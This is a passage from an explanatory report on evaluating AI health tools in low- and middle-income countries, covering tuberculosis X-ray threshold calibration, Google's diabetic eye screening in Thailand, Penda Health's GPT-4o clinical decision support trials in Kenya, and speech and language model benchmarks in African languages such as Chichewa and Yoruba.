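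The Manila ranking method would work well here. If a programme keeps its X-rays and sputum results, it can run the X-rays through the new version before switching. It can then find the score at which it would refer the same number of people, and check which known cases the new version would miss. The method depends on the manufacturer's cooperation because, according to the Stop TB Partnership, only the manufacturer can change the threshold inside the software.

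### A full study or a quicker adjustment

WHO's calibration toolkit, a guide with a study plan and an online calculator, is more thorough. Everyone in the study gives sputum, whatever their score. Staff then enter the scores, the test results, the size of the population, how common tuberculosis is and the price of a test. For every possible threshold, the calculator estimates how many cases the programme would find and miss, and what the tests would cost.

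| | WHO study | Manila method |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives sputum | Everyone | People above the threshold or with symptoms |
| Data needed to choose a first threshold | About 2,760 people if 5% have tuberculosis, 6,900 if 2% do | 641 earlier X-rays and the radiologists' referral rate |
| Basis for the threshold | Estimated sensitivity, specificity and cost | Laboratory capacity, then test results by score |
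| Can estimate cases missed among low scorers | Yes | No |
| Skills needed | Substantial statistics | Ranking scores and working out percentages |

Nearly 5% of the people screened in Tondo had a positive test, so a full study there would have needed about 2,760 people. At 30 sputum tests a day, screening them would have taken 92 days, or about seven months for a truck that went out three days a week. The tests alone would have cost about $36,000. Unless the laboratory expanded, the truck would also have had to screen 30 people a day instead of up to 87. Where only 0.5% of people have tuberculosis, the study would need 27,600 people and about $359,000 for tests. WHO warns that the cost may be prohibitive where fewer than 1% have the disease.

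Programmes also have cheaper options. WHO allows a study that uses existing records from 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without, provided that these people resemble those the programme will screen. The manufacturer of CAD4TB offers programmes that buy through an international supply scheme a one-off calibration on up to 200 local X-rays, 100 from people with tuberculosis and 100 normal ones. If the normal group really contains only normal X-rays, it leaves out the scarred lungs that cause many false alarms, so a programme using the resulting threshold may refer more people than expected.

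The Stop TB Partnership also describes an intermediate method, developed with Google, in which a programme picks a starting threshold and refines it through repeated analysis until it reaches a stated target. The Manila team did something similar with simpler statistics. This method is a large improvement for a programme that would otherwise keep the manufacturer's threshold. Its main weakness is the lack of information about people with low scores, and regularly testing a random sample of them would help fill that gap.

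The quick method is riskier in Malawi than in Manila. The Manila team had no reliable data on HIV, so it could not check how the threshold affected people with HIV. The ministry hasn't bought its software yet, so it could follow WHO's advice to countries in that position and start collecting X-rays and sputum results now from everyone who comes for screening at a few typical clinics. It could then use those records to calibrate whichever product it chose, and later each new version.

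## Trying the system in real clinics and measuring outcomes

After Malawi's health ministry has chosen its tuberculosis software and set a threshold, it still doesn't know whether more people will get treated. Suppose 100 people with tuberculosis come to its clinics and the software flags 90 of them. If 80% of those give a sputum sample, the laboratory detects 85% of the cases it tests, and 75% of the people with a positive result come back for treatment, about 46 of the original 100 start treatment. Software that flagged 95 people instead of 90 would raise this to about 48. With the original software, same-day results that raised the share of people starting treatment after a positive result from 75% to 90% would bring the total to about 55.

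These numbers are invented, but they show why an accurate model can make little difference. The software can also affect the other steps. It may slow the queue so much that some people go home before their X-ray, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop reading its alerts.

### From a silent run to a trial

In a silent run, the software reads every patient's X-ray in a working clinic, but staff never see the results. The ministry would learn how often the software crashes, how long a reading takes on a slow connection and how many people it would refer on a busy day. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar plan to record community health workers' consultations in Rwanda and judge how useful a language model's advice might be.

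Silent runs carry little risk, although someone must decide beforehand what to do if the software detects a serious illness that staff have missed. Because staff don't see the software's advice during a silent run, it can't show how they would respond.

In a small supervised pilot, staff see the system's output, and an expert checks each case before a mistake can do harm. But staff may work more carefully than usual when they know someone is watching, and a pilot is too small to rule out uncommon harms. Even if nothing goes wrong for 300 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 100.

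To find out whether the system helps patients, researchers need to compare patients treated with it to similar patients who get ordinary care, ideally assigning them at random. They can randomise individual patients, but a clinician who learns something from the software with one patient may then use it to treat a patient in the ordinary-care group. Randomising clinicians or whole clinics reduces this problem but requires more patients, just as sampling by village does in an accuracy test.

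A ministry that plans to install the software everywhere can draw lots for the order in which clinics get it. Each month, it can compare the clinics that have the software with those still waiting. Comparing each clinic only with its own past gives weaker evidence, since a new nurse or a shortage of test kits could also change the results.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which outcome to measure. Deaths matter most, but they are harder to link to the software than the quality of a clinician's notes is, because deaths have many other causes. For Malawi, a sensible compromise would be the number of people who start tuberculosis treatment within a month.

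### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease performed very well on stored photographs and had problems when first used in clinics in Thailand, but later proved accurate there. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Its national screening programme, which began in 2013, aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes but reached fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked people trained to read the photographs.

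*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the system on 25,326 stored photographs from this programme. The system's sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, a mix of doctors, nurses and technicians. Specificity was 96% for the system and 98% for the graders.

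Those figures are somewhat too high. The researchers left out about 4,600 photographs, or 15%, that the system or the grader had judged unreadable. They also generally assumed that when the system and the grader agreed, both were right. After specialists rechecked a random 5% of those agreements, the estimated sensitivity fell to 86% for the system and 61% for the graders. The system's lead, which is what matters to a country choosing between the two, hardly changed.

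Google then put the system into 11 clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses had previously emailed most photographs to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks, and typically got the results one to two weeks later. The system was supposed to give an answer within minutes.

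According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images without giving a result. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the system had been trained on high-quality scans and rejected any image below a set standard. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong.

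Slow internet was another problem. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only 10 people in the first two hours.

Some nurses hoped the system would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. "They don't believe us," one said. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

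During the study, Google changed the process so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients travelled only if a specialist thought they needed to (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists.

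But 31.5% of the patients were referred for disease, an unreadable image or poor eyesight. The study also had no comparison group without the system, so it couldn't show whether the system helped more people get treatment or keep their sight. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called benefits such as better attendance at follow-up appointments "implied but unproven". They also warned that there might not be enough specialists to treat the people the system found.

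Google has since licensed the model to companies in Thailand and India. In *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, Google reports more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Brant and colleagues report a similar number for the Indian state of Tamil Nadu alone, so probably few of the screenings were in Thailand.

The Thai partner, Perceptra, aims to support about 1 million screenings over 10 years, free to patients, according to *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025). Six million people in Thailand have diabetes, so this would reach under 2% of them a year. Under a separate agreement with the drug company Bayer, the health ministry aims to expand AI eye screening from 2 million people to 4 million, the Thai news site Sanook reported in November 2026.

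### Which of the Thai problems came from data

People cite the Thai clinics as evidence that models trained on clean data fail in poorer places, and also as evidence that infrastructure matters more than data. The problems had different causes:

| Problem | Main cause | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected images | Dim rooms and hurried photography, plus a model trained on high-quality scans | Better light and more time per patient, plus training on poorer images |
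| Slow uploads | Weak internet connections | Software that runs inside the clinic |
| Unnecessary journeys | The rule for handling rejected images | Remote review by a specialist |
| Limited access to treatment | Few specialists outside Bangkok | More eye doctors in the provinces |

Training data can explain only the rejected images, and probably not most of those. In the study of stored photographs, specialists rechecked a sample of the cases where the system and the graders disagreed about whether a picture was readable. They sided with the system 71% of the time. If the clinics were similar, many of the rejected pictures were too poor for anyone to read, and better training data would not have helped.

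The system was also accurate in live use, so the Thai case is much better evidence for the infrastructure view than for the view that data are the main problem. But it doesn't settle the question for other systems. The British COVID-19 models did badly when researchers tested them on past Vietnamese hospital records, so slow connections and hurried nurses can't have been the cause.

### Whether faster results bring patients to a specialist

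Two African trials have since measured whether people attend follow-up care, one of the benefits that Yuan and Lee called unproven. The larger trial randomised 2,378 people at diabetic eye screening in Tanzania. Half got an immediate result from AI and discussed it face to face with a health worker. The others waited for a person to grade their photographs and then got a phone call. The call typically came after two to four weeks, according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*.

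*Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports results from a trial the school helped to run. Among people whose disease needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other group.

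This is a large improvement, but part of it may come from how the researchers counted. If the eight weeks started at screening, people in the standard group had only four to six weeks to see a specialist after hearing their result. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the conversation. A trained grader in the clinic might achieve the same improvement, if Tanzania had enough graders. Nearly two thirds of the people who needed a specialist still didn't see one within eight weeks.

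A smaller trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating the effect of giving people their results quickly. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic eye disease, reports that the researchers randomised 275 people whom AI had already flagged. Of those who got their results immediately, 51.5% followed the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who got them later, after a person had graded their images. The difference was only just statistically significant.

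In both trials, much of the benefit seems to come from giving patients their results before they go home. Clinics with internet connections as slow as those in Thailand could lose this benefit, no matter how accurate the model is.

### Language models that check a clinician's work

Penda Health is a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Penda's AI Consult software sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that looks for mistakes, but the clinician makes every decision. In the current version, a green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can ignore, and a red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

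Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The software now runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer, because late advice was no use, and relaxed its rules on incomplete patient histories to reduce red warnings.

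An earlier version worked only when clinicians pressed a button. Penda's own staff checked 100 of its answers and found none that were unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful answers in a sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. A hospital should be wary of relying only on its own staff's review.

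Some of the model's errors came from a lack of local context. It interpreted "FGC", the clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Of the 115 harmful suggestions, 67 ended up at least partly in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, the software reduced or removed a risk in what the clinician had first written. That is a narrow margin, and counting visits doesn't distinguish a minor dosing error from a missed emergency. A follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

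Controlled comparisons have followed. The most important is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial at Penda by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports another trial, from Pakistan.

| | Kenya, 2025 study | Kenya, 2026 trial | Pakistan trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinical officers | 58 physicians |
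| Comparison group | Clinicians without AI Consult | Clinical officers without AI Consult | Physicians using conventional resources |
| Randomised | Penda assigned the tool to half its clinicians | Yes, by clinical officer | Yes, by physician |
| Outcome | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days | Score for diagnostic reasoning |
| Result with the model | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% | 71% |
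| Result without it | – | 2.0% | 43% |

In the 2025 study, treatment errors were less common with the tool, but patients' reported recovery didn't clearly change. The published figures imply that doctors found a treatment error in about 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. In follow-up calls, 4.3% of patients seen without it and 3.8% seen with it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the errors evidently made no difference that patients noticed, perhaps because many common infections clear up anyway.

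The doctors who looked for errors saw only the notes, so a clinician whom the software had prompted to write fuller notes would look better even if the patient got the same care. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that simply installs it may see less benefit.

In the 2026 trial, a treatment counted as failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis. Failures were slightly more common with the software, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. The adjustment probably mattered because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, supplied 23%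 of the patients in the software group and 9% of those in the other group.

The adjustment can't remove all the uncertainty, because the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the software group and 29 in the other. Those numbers are small compared with 9,691, but not compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

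n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the software, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The researchers planned for a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting that takes about 2,300 patients in each group, or 7,700 in total after allowing for patients who share a clinician and for 10% who drop out, and they aimed for 9,000. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 in total. The trial could therefore easily have missed a one-quarter reduction in failures, which would be an excellent result for a model that cost $0.04 per patient.

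A panel judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them fully and 57% partly. The panel thought most of the clinicians' responses were not clinically justified. The software improved the notes and cut spending on antibiotics by about $0.15 per patient, but the researchers found no clear change in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

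Averages over 14 days can hide rare but important benefits and harms. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and says she would have sent the child home if AI Consult hadn't prompted her. A specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Missing it might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks. Reviewers attributed none of the six deaths during the trial to the software, but a trial of this size can't rule out rare fatal mistakes.

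The Pakistani trial had a much larger effect, but its physicians worked on test cases and had all been trained to use AI. Language models have also outperformed clinicians on written cases in Kenya and Rwanda, according to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Written cases already contain the important facts, whereas in a clinic somebody has to ask the right question and the patient has to be able to afford the test. The 2026 trial is therefore the better guide to what a health ministry can expect, at least from GPT-4o in well-run city clinics. Newer models may do better, and clinics with lower standards to begin with may improve more.

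Nineteen primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria, already use a language-model tool, but the evaluation in *IyàwóBench* (2026) uses 200 invented cases based on real visits, so it can't show what happened to the patients.

### When an imperfect tool is better than no specialist

It is fair to compare an imperfect tool with having no specialist at all, as supporters usually do, only if the patient would otherwise get no care. At Penda, patients without AI Consult still saw a clinical officer. In Thailand, patients without the AI system had a nurse and, after a week or two, an eye doctor's opinion. The Thai system found more disease than the graders it would assist or replace, which is a stronger argument for using it than a shortage of specialists alone.

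Even when there is no alternative, a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. The skin app in Uganda recognised none of the fungal infections but reportedly most of the dermatitis. Treating a fungal infection with a steroid cream meant for dermatitis can make the infection worse. A missed case does less direct damage, because the person would also have gone undiagnosed without screening, but a clean result may persuade someone with failing sight to put off seeing a doctor. This makes it especially risky to give clean results on unreadable photographs, as the software did in the Indian house-to-house study.

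False alarms can also deprive other people of care. Suppose a district has 10,000 people with diabetes, 500 of whom need eye treatment, and its hospital has 1,000 eye appointments a year. Without screening, people come because their sight is failing, and 300 of the 1,000 patients seen need treatment.

The district then introduces software that flags 2,500 people, including 400 of the 500 who need treatment. If the hospital fills its 1,000 appointments from those 2,500 people in no particular order, it sees only about 160 who need treatment. With a higher threshold, the software might flag 900 people, including 360 of the 500. The hospital could see all 900 and still have 100 appointments left.

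Finding 160 early cases could do more good than finding 300 late ones, because treatment works better before people lose their sight. But a district that can't provide more appointments may do better with software that finds fewer cases and raises fewer false alarms.

A tool can also displace care in the long term. Clinicians who rely on software may lose some of their own skill, a risk the Penda researchers raise but did not measure. Services can shut down too, as Babylon Health's digital service in Rwanda did in 2023 after the company's financial collapse. A health system that had trained fewer clinicians because of such a service would then be worse off than before the service began.

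In Malawi, the alternative to the tuberculosis software is probably a nurse who asks about coughs, fevers and weight loss and sends some people for a sputum test, rather than a radiologist or no screening at all. If a clinic's laboratory can do 30 tests a day, the ministry should compare how many people start treatment when the software chooses who gets tested with how many start when the nurse chooses.

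## Testing language and speech systems in local languages

Suppose Malawi's health ministry also wants a phone line where people can ask about tuberculosis in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. One program would turn the caller's speech into text, a language model would write an answer, and a synthetic voice would read it out. A mistake at any step could mislead the caller. A developer's accuracy figures may come from typed exam questions or from people reading aloud in quiet rooms, rather than from phone calls.

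### How scarce text lowers quality

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and low-resource languages have little of it, however many people speak them. In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared the number of speakers of different languages with the number of web addresses in each. English alone accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Languages spoken mainly in LMICs, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers, have few addresses per speaker. The comparison is only a rough guide to where training text is short, and it doesn't measure how well any model works in any language.

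A model trained on few examples of a language may handle greetings well but get a word like "sputum" wrong. Much of the text in small languages is translated, and translations often keep the subjects and phrasing of the original. Some of what a Malawian caller needs to know, such as which clinics do a rapid sputum test, may not be on the web in any language.

Scarce text can also make a language more expensive to use. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers build the list from text that is mostly in large languages, so a common English word usually gets its own token, while a Chichewa word may take several. Companies charge by the token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a question of 500 tokens and an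 answer of 300 would cost 1.6 cents, and a million such exchanges would cost $16,000. If, for illustration, the same exchange took three times as many tokens in Chichewa, a million would cost $48,000. The ministry could find the real ratio by counting the tokens in the same leaflet in both languages.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, may also carry over less well to languages with little training text.

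### What goes wrong with speech

Speech software needs recordings as well as text, and the recordings often come from a narrow group of speakers. ICTworks' *Voice Isn’t Failing LMICs* (2026), a guest post by the language nonprofit CLEAR Global, says that young men with urban accents dominate existing collections. It adds that Portuguese software usually works for speakers in Brazil or Portugal and fails those in Angola and Mozambique. The post gives no error rates, and CLEAR Global has an interest in more spending on language data. But its argument for using speech is strong. In parts of Mozambique, 81% of women cannot read and only 20% understand Portuguese, so a text service in Portuguese would exclude most of them.

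Background noise makes speech harder to recognize, and phone lines cut off the high frequencies that help distinguish consonants like "s" and "f". Many callers also switch languages mid-sentence. A caller might describe a cough in Chichewa and then say "X-ray" or "HIV test" in English, and software built for one language can garble or drop the English words.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

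word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If a caller says "I have been coughing blood since Friday" and the software drops "blood", the error rate is only one word in seven, or 14%, but the transcript has lost the most important word. Another transcript of the same sentence could misspell three unimportant words, score 43% and still lead to the right advice. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) therefore proposes "switch-aware" measures to expose failures that a single overall rate hides in speech that mixes English with Yoruba, one of Nigeria's largest languages.

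In *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) report the broadest recent test of mixed speech in Africa. They collected 61 hours of conversation in 16 African languages and varieties from YouTube videos and podcasts, and paid native speakers to transcribe it. They then ran five speech systems on 12 of the languages.

| System | Description | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Sahara V2.5 | Built for African languages | 35.9% |
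| Omnilingual LLM 7B | Open model for more than 1,600 languages | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 | Google's general commercial model | 55.1% |
| ElevenLabs | Commercial speech service | 56.5% |
| Sahara V2 | Earlier version of Sahara | 59.9% |

No system had an error rate below 24% in any language. Luganda, spoken in Uganda, had the highest average error rate across the five systems, at 81%, followed by Yoruba at 71% and Igbo at 69%, both spoken in Nigeria. Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin each averaged around 38%.

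The systems could perform worse on a phone helpline than they did in this test. YouTube speakers and podcasters often have better microphones than callers do, and the researchers told each system which language was the main one, which a helpline may not know in advance.

Ashungafac and colleagues, who all work for Sahara's maker, Intron Health, conclude that training aimed at Africa matters more than a model's size. Their results only partly support this, because Sahara V2 was built for Africa but came last. The rules for which spellings count as correct are not public, and annotators from the company's own pool checked them, so the scoring may favor Sahara's spellings. But Sahara V2.5 led Gemini 3.6 on Amharic, an Ethiopian language, by 24.6% to 45.1%, and spelling rules alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

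Mixing languages is probably not the only reason for the high error rates. Ashungafac and colleagues measure mixing with an index that, for two languages, is 100 minus the percentage of words in the main one. A ten-word sentence with seven Yoruba words and three English ones scores 30. Swahili and Luganda scored nearly the same, 25.7 and 25.6, and the Swahili speakers switched languages more than twice as often as the Luganda speakers. Yet the systems made about half as many errors in Swahili. The researchers suspect that the systems were trained on more and better Swahili. They mainly compare their error rates with published results for single-language recordings, which tend to be cleaner and less conversational, so the recordings may explain some of the difference. Asking the same speakers to say the same things in one language would show how much switching adds to the error rate.

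### How translated questions and clean recordings flatter a model

Many language benchmarks start from an English test. The popular MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to American law, has been translated into dozens of languages. Translation is cheap and makes it easy to compare a model's performance across languages. But the questions still cover what American examiners chose to ask, and translators write complete, correctly spelled sentences, which people typing in a hurry often don't. The English originals have also been online for years, so a model trained on them may answer a Yoruba question correctly just by matching it to the English version.

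Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, averaged 93.2% on Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages and consists largely of translated questions. The model scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, which takes its questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. The share of wrong answers was therefore about 40% higher on the local exams. Translation alone can't explain this gap, because the local exams may be harder and the two tests cover different languages. Still, a score of 90.5% on locally written questions makes it hard to argue that the model's ability in these languages is only an effect of translated tests.

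Clean recordings make speech software look more accurate than it is in everyday use. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) introduces the first public ranking of speech systems for Bambara, the main language of Mali. The ranking deliberately uses a "pure" form of the language, to match collection projects that often forbid slang, mixed languages and background noise. Experts checked the transcripts, so the ranking is useful for choosing between systems, but the systems would probably make more errors on a street in Bamako.

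Scoring rules can also make a system look better than it is. Yoruba spelling uses marks for tone and vowel quality, and without them *igba* can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg". Many tests delete the marks before comparing transcripts, so a system gets credit without identifying which word was spoken. Ashungafac and colleagues kept the marks, so their error rates are higher than if they had deleted them. A buyer comparing two error rates needs to know whether both tests treated the marks the same way.

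### Building a fair test

The ministry could build its own test for the Chichewa phone line in five steps:

1. Collect real questions from nurses, clinics and any existing helpline. Remove names, but keep the misspellings, slang and English words.
2. Ask Chichewa speakers to write further questions about rare but dangerous situations, such as a child coughing blood. They should start in Chichewa and not from an English list.
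3. Have Malawian clinicians write the correct answers from the national guidelines. Advice that is right in the United States may depend on a drug or test that Malawian clinics don't have.
4. Have a translator put every question into English, and have a second person translate it back to catch changes in meaning.
5. Record the Chichewa questions on ordinary phones, with callers of different ages, sexes and regions speaking from where they would normally call.

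Clinicians who speak Chichewa can then grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The ministry should keep the questions private, because a developer who had them could train a system on them. Real messages are worth collecting even for tests in English. At Penda Health in Kenya, the model misread a local abbreviation that no textbook question would have contained.

The English versions make it possible to separate a language gap from a knowledge gap. Suppose the ministry asks 100 questions about tuberculosis care in Malawi in four ways. The results here are invented:

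| How the model received the question | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Typed English, with the relevant page of the guidelines | 92 |
| Typed English | 70 |
| Typed Chichewa | 58 |
| Spoken Chichewa | 43 |

Adding the guideline page raises the score by 22, so the system had got those answers wrong because it lacked a local fact. This knowledge gap exists even in English. The system loses another 12 correct answers when the test moves from typed English to typed Chichewa, which is the language gap, and a further 15 when speech has to be turned into text. If the ministry had tested only spoken Chichewa, it might have blamed the language for the score of 43, although the largest single loss came from missing local facts.

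The ministry could address each gap separately by supplying the guidelines with every question, translating typed questions into English before the model answers them, or buying better speech recognition. Combining these remedies may improve results by less than the sum of their separate gains, since a model might make poor use of English guidelines when it has to answer in Chichewa. The ministry should therefore test the combined system again before opening the line.

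Comparing answers question by question also shows whether a gap could be due to chance. Suppose the model got 15 questions right only in typed English and 3 right only in typed Chichewa, which accounts for the gap of 12. If the language made no difference, fewer than 1 in 100 tests would produce a split at least that uneven. A split of 9 to 6 could easily happen by chance.

*IrokoBench* (2024) used the same idea on a larger scale, with human translators putting the same questions into languages from four regions of Africa. Every model it tested did much worse in the African languages than in English. The models did better in Swahili than in the other African languages, probably because Swahili is often used as a benchmark, according to the paper.

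### What the Nigerian triage test measured

A test can come from a local health service and still reveal nothing about local languages. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, asked three language models how urgently to refer patients with fever. They work for Iyawo Health, which runs a triage service in Oyo State, Nigeria, and they based 200 invented cases on statistics from 1,200 real consultations. The July 2026 paper's percentages give these numbers of correct decisions:

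| Correct decision | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refer immediately | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Refer the same day | 60 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| Treat at the clinic | 40 | 21 | 31 | 38 |
| All cases | 200 | 126 | 136 | 92 |

The company's earlier safety score counted an emergency as a failure only if the model kept the patient at the clinic, so either an urgent or a less urgent referral passed. All three models scored 100%, even though Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, chose the less urgent referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies. A delay of several hours can be fatal in meningitis, so a safety score that treats the two referrals as equal can hide dangerous errors.

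The paper's other conclusions are less reliable. Gabriel and Olawuyi say that every model showed at least one of the failure patterns they defined, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 meets none of the definitions. It comes closest to excessive referral, which applies when a model keeps no more than 30% of mild cases at the clinic, but it kept 52.5%. They also rank Llama 3.3 70B first for a typical Nigerian health system, but applying their published penalties for each type of mistake to the decisions in the table would put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first.

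Half of the test cases were emergencies, far more than a clinic would normally see. If 900 of 1,000 patients had mild illnesses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made mistakes at the same rate, it would refer about 430 of those 900 unnecessarily. The model missed no emergencies in the test, but a hospital might not cope with that many unnecessary referrals.

Iyawo Health's service works in English, Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, but the paper reports no results by language. Each case was a structured list of age, temperature, symptoms and test results, so the models were not tested on, for example, a mother's description of her child's fever in Pidgin. The results are evidence about how models apply referral rules, but not for or against a language gap.

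### Whether larger models close the gap

For written questions, newer models have closed much of the gap in the languages that companies test. Anthropic gives scores on translated MMLU questions as a percentage of each model's own English score, and in 2025 its models were still far behind in Yoruba:

| Model | Released | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 89.8% | 80.3% |
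| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 78.3% | 52.7% |

The gap was smaller in Hindi and Bengali, where Claude Opus 4.1 already reached 96.8% and 95.7%. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, now scores nearly as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English, according to the newer Anthropic table cited at the start. That table uses a somewhat different set of translated questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

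Haiku 4.5, the small model in the table, did much worse in Yoruba than the two larger models. Its Yoruba score was 52.7% of its English score, but that figure overstates how well it did, because the questions have four options and guessing gets a quarter of them right. If Haiku 4.5 scored 90% in English, its Yoruba score would have been about 47%, roughly a third of the way from the 25% expected from guessing to its English score.

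Other benchmarks also show newer models improving. On Global MMLU, Anthropic reports 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92.5% for Claude Opus 5, 93.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, which it tested in September 2026. On MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English and includes questions about local culture, the same models scored 89.3%, 92.1%, 92.9% and 93.0%. Google's models have improved too. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with Anthropic's best model on a multilingual version of MMLU, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

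A high average across languages can hide a low score in one of them. If Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.8% in 41 of the 42 Global MMLU languages and 60% in the other, its average would still be 94.0%. A ministry should therefore ask for the score in its own language. Chichewa, for example, is one of the 42, so a score for it should exist.

Research papers often make the gap between English and local languages look larger than it is now, because they take months to write and the models they test are no longer new when the papers are published. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) finds that every model it tested did better in English than in the average of 14 African languages. The models included Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, both well over a year old by then. Even so, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English when it only had to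 identify a text's topic. Translation was harder, because the model had to write in the language as well as understand it.

Models from several generations ago also showed this difference between understanding and writing. In 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* acknowledged weaker performance in low-resource languages. Yet *From LLM to NMT* (2024) found that, when translating into English, Claude 3 Opus beat strong systems such as Google Translate on a quarter of the language pairs tested. On the Chichewa line, a model may therefore understand a caller's question but still write a clumsy answer. Multiple-choice tests can't reveal this because the model only picks an option.

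Small open models, which a clinic could run without an internet connection, have improved much less evenly. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) gave one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training on African languages. The paper scored its translations from English by their overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100:

| Language | Before extra training | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Swahili | 37.7 | 59.5 |
| Zulu | 12.4 | 49.7 |
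| Chichewa | 12.5 | 45.6 |
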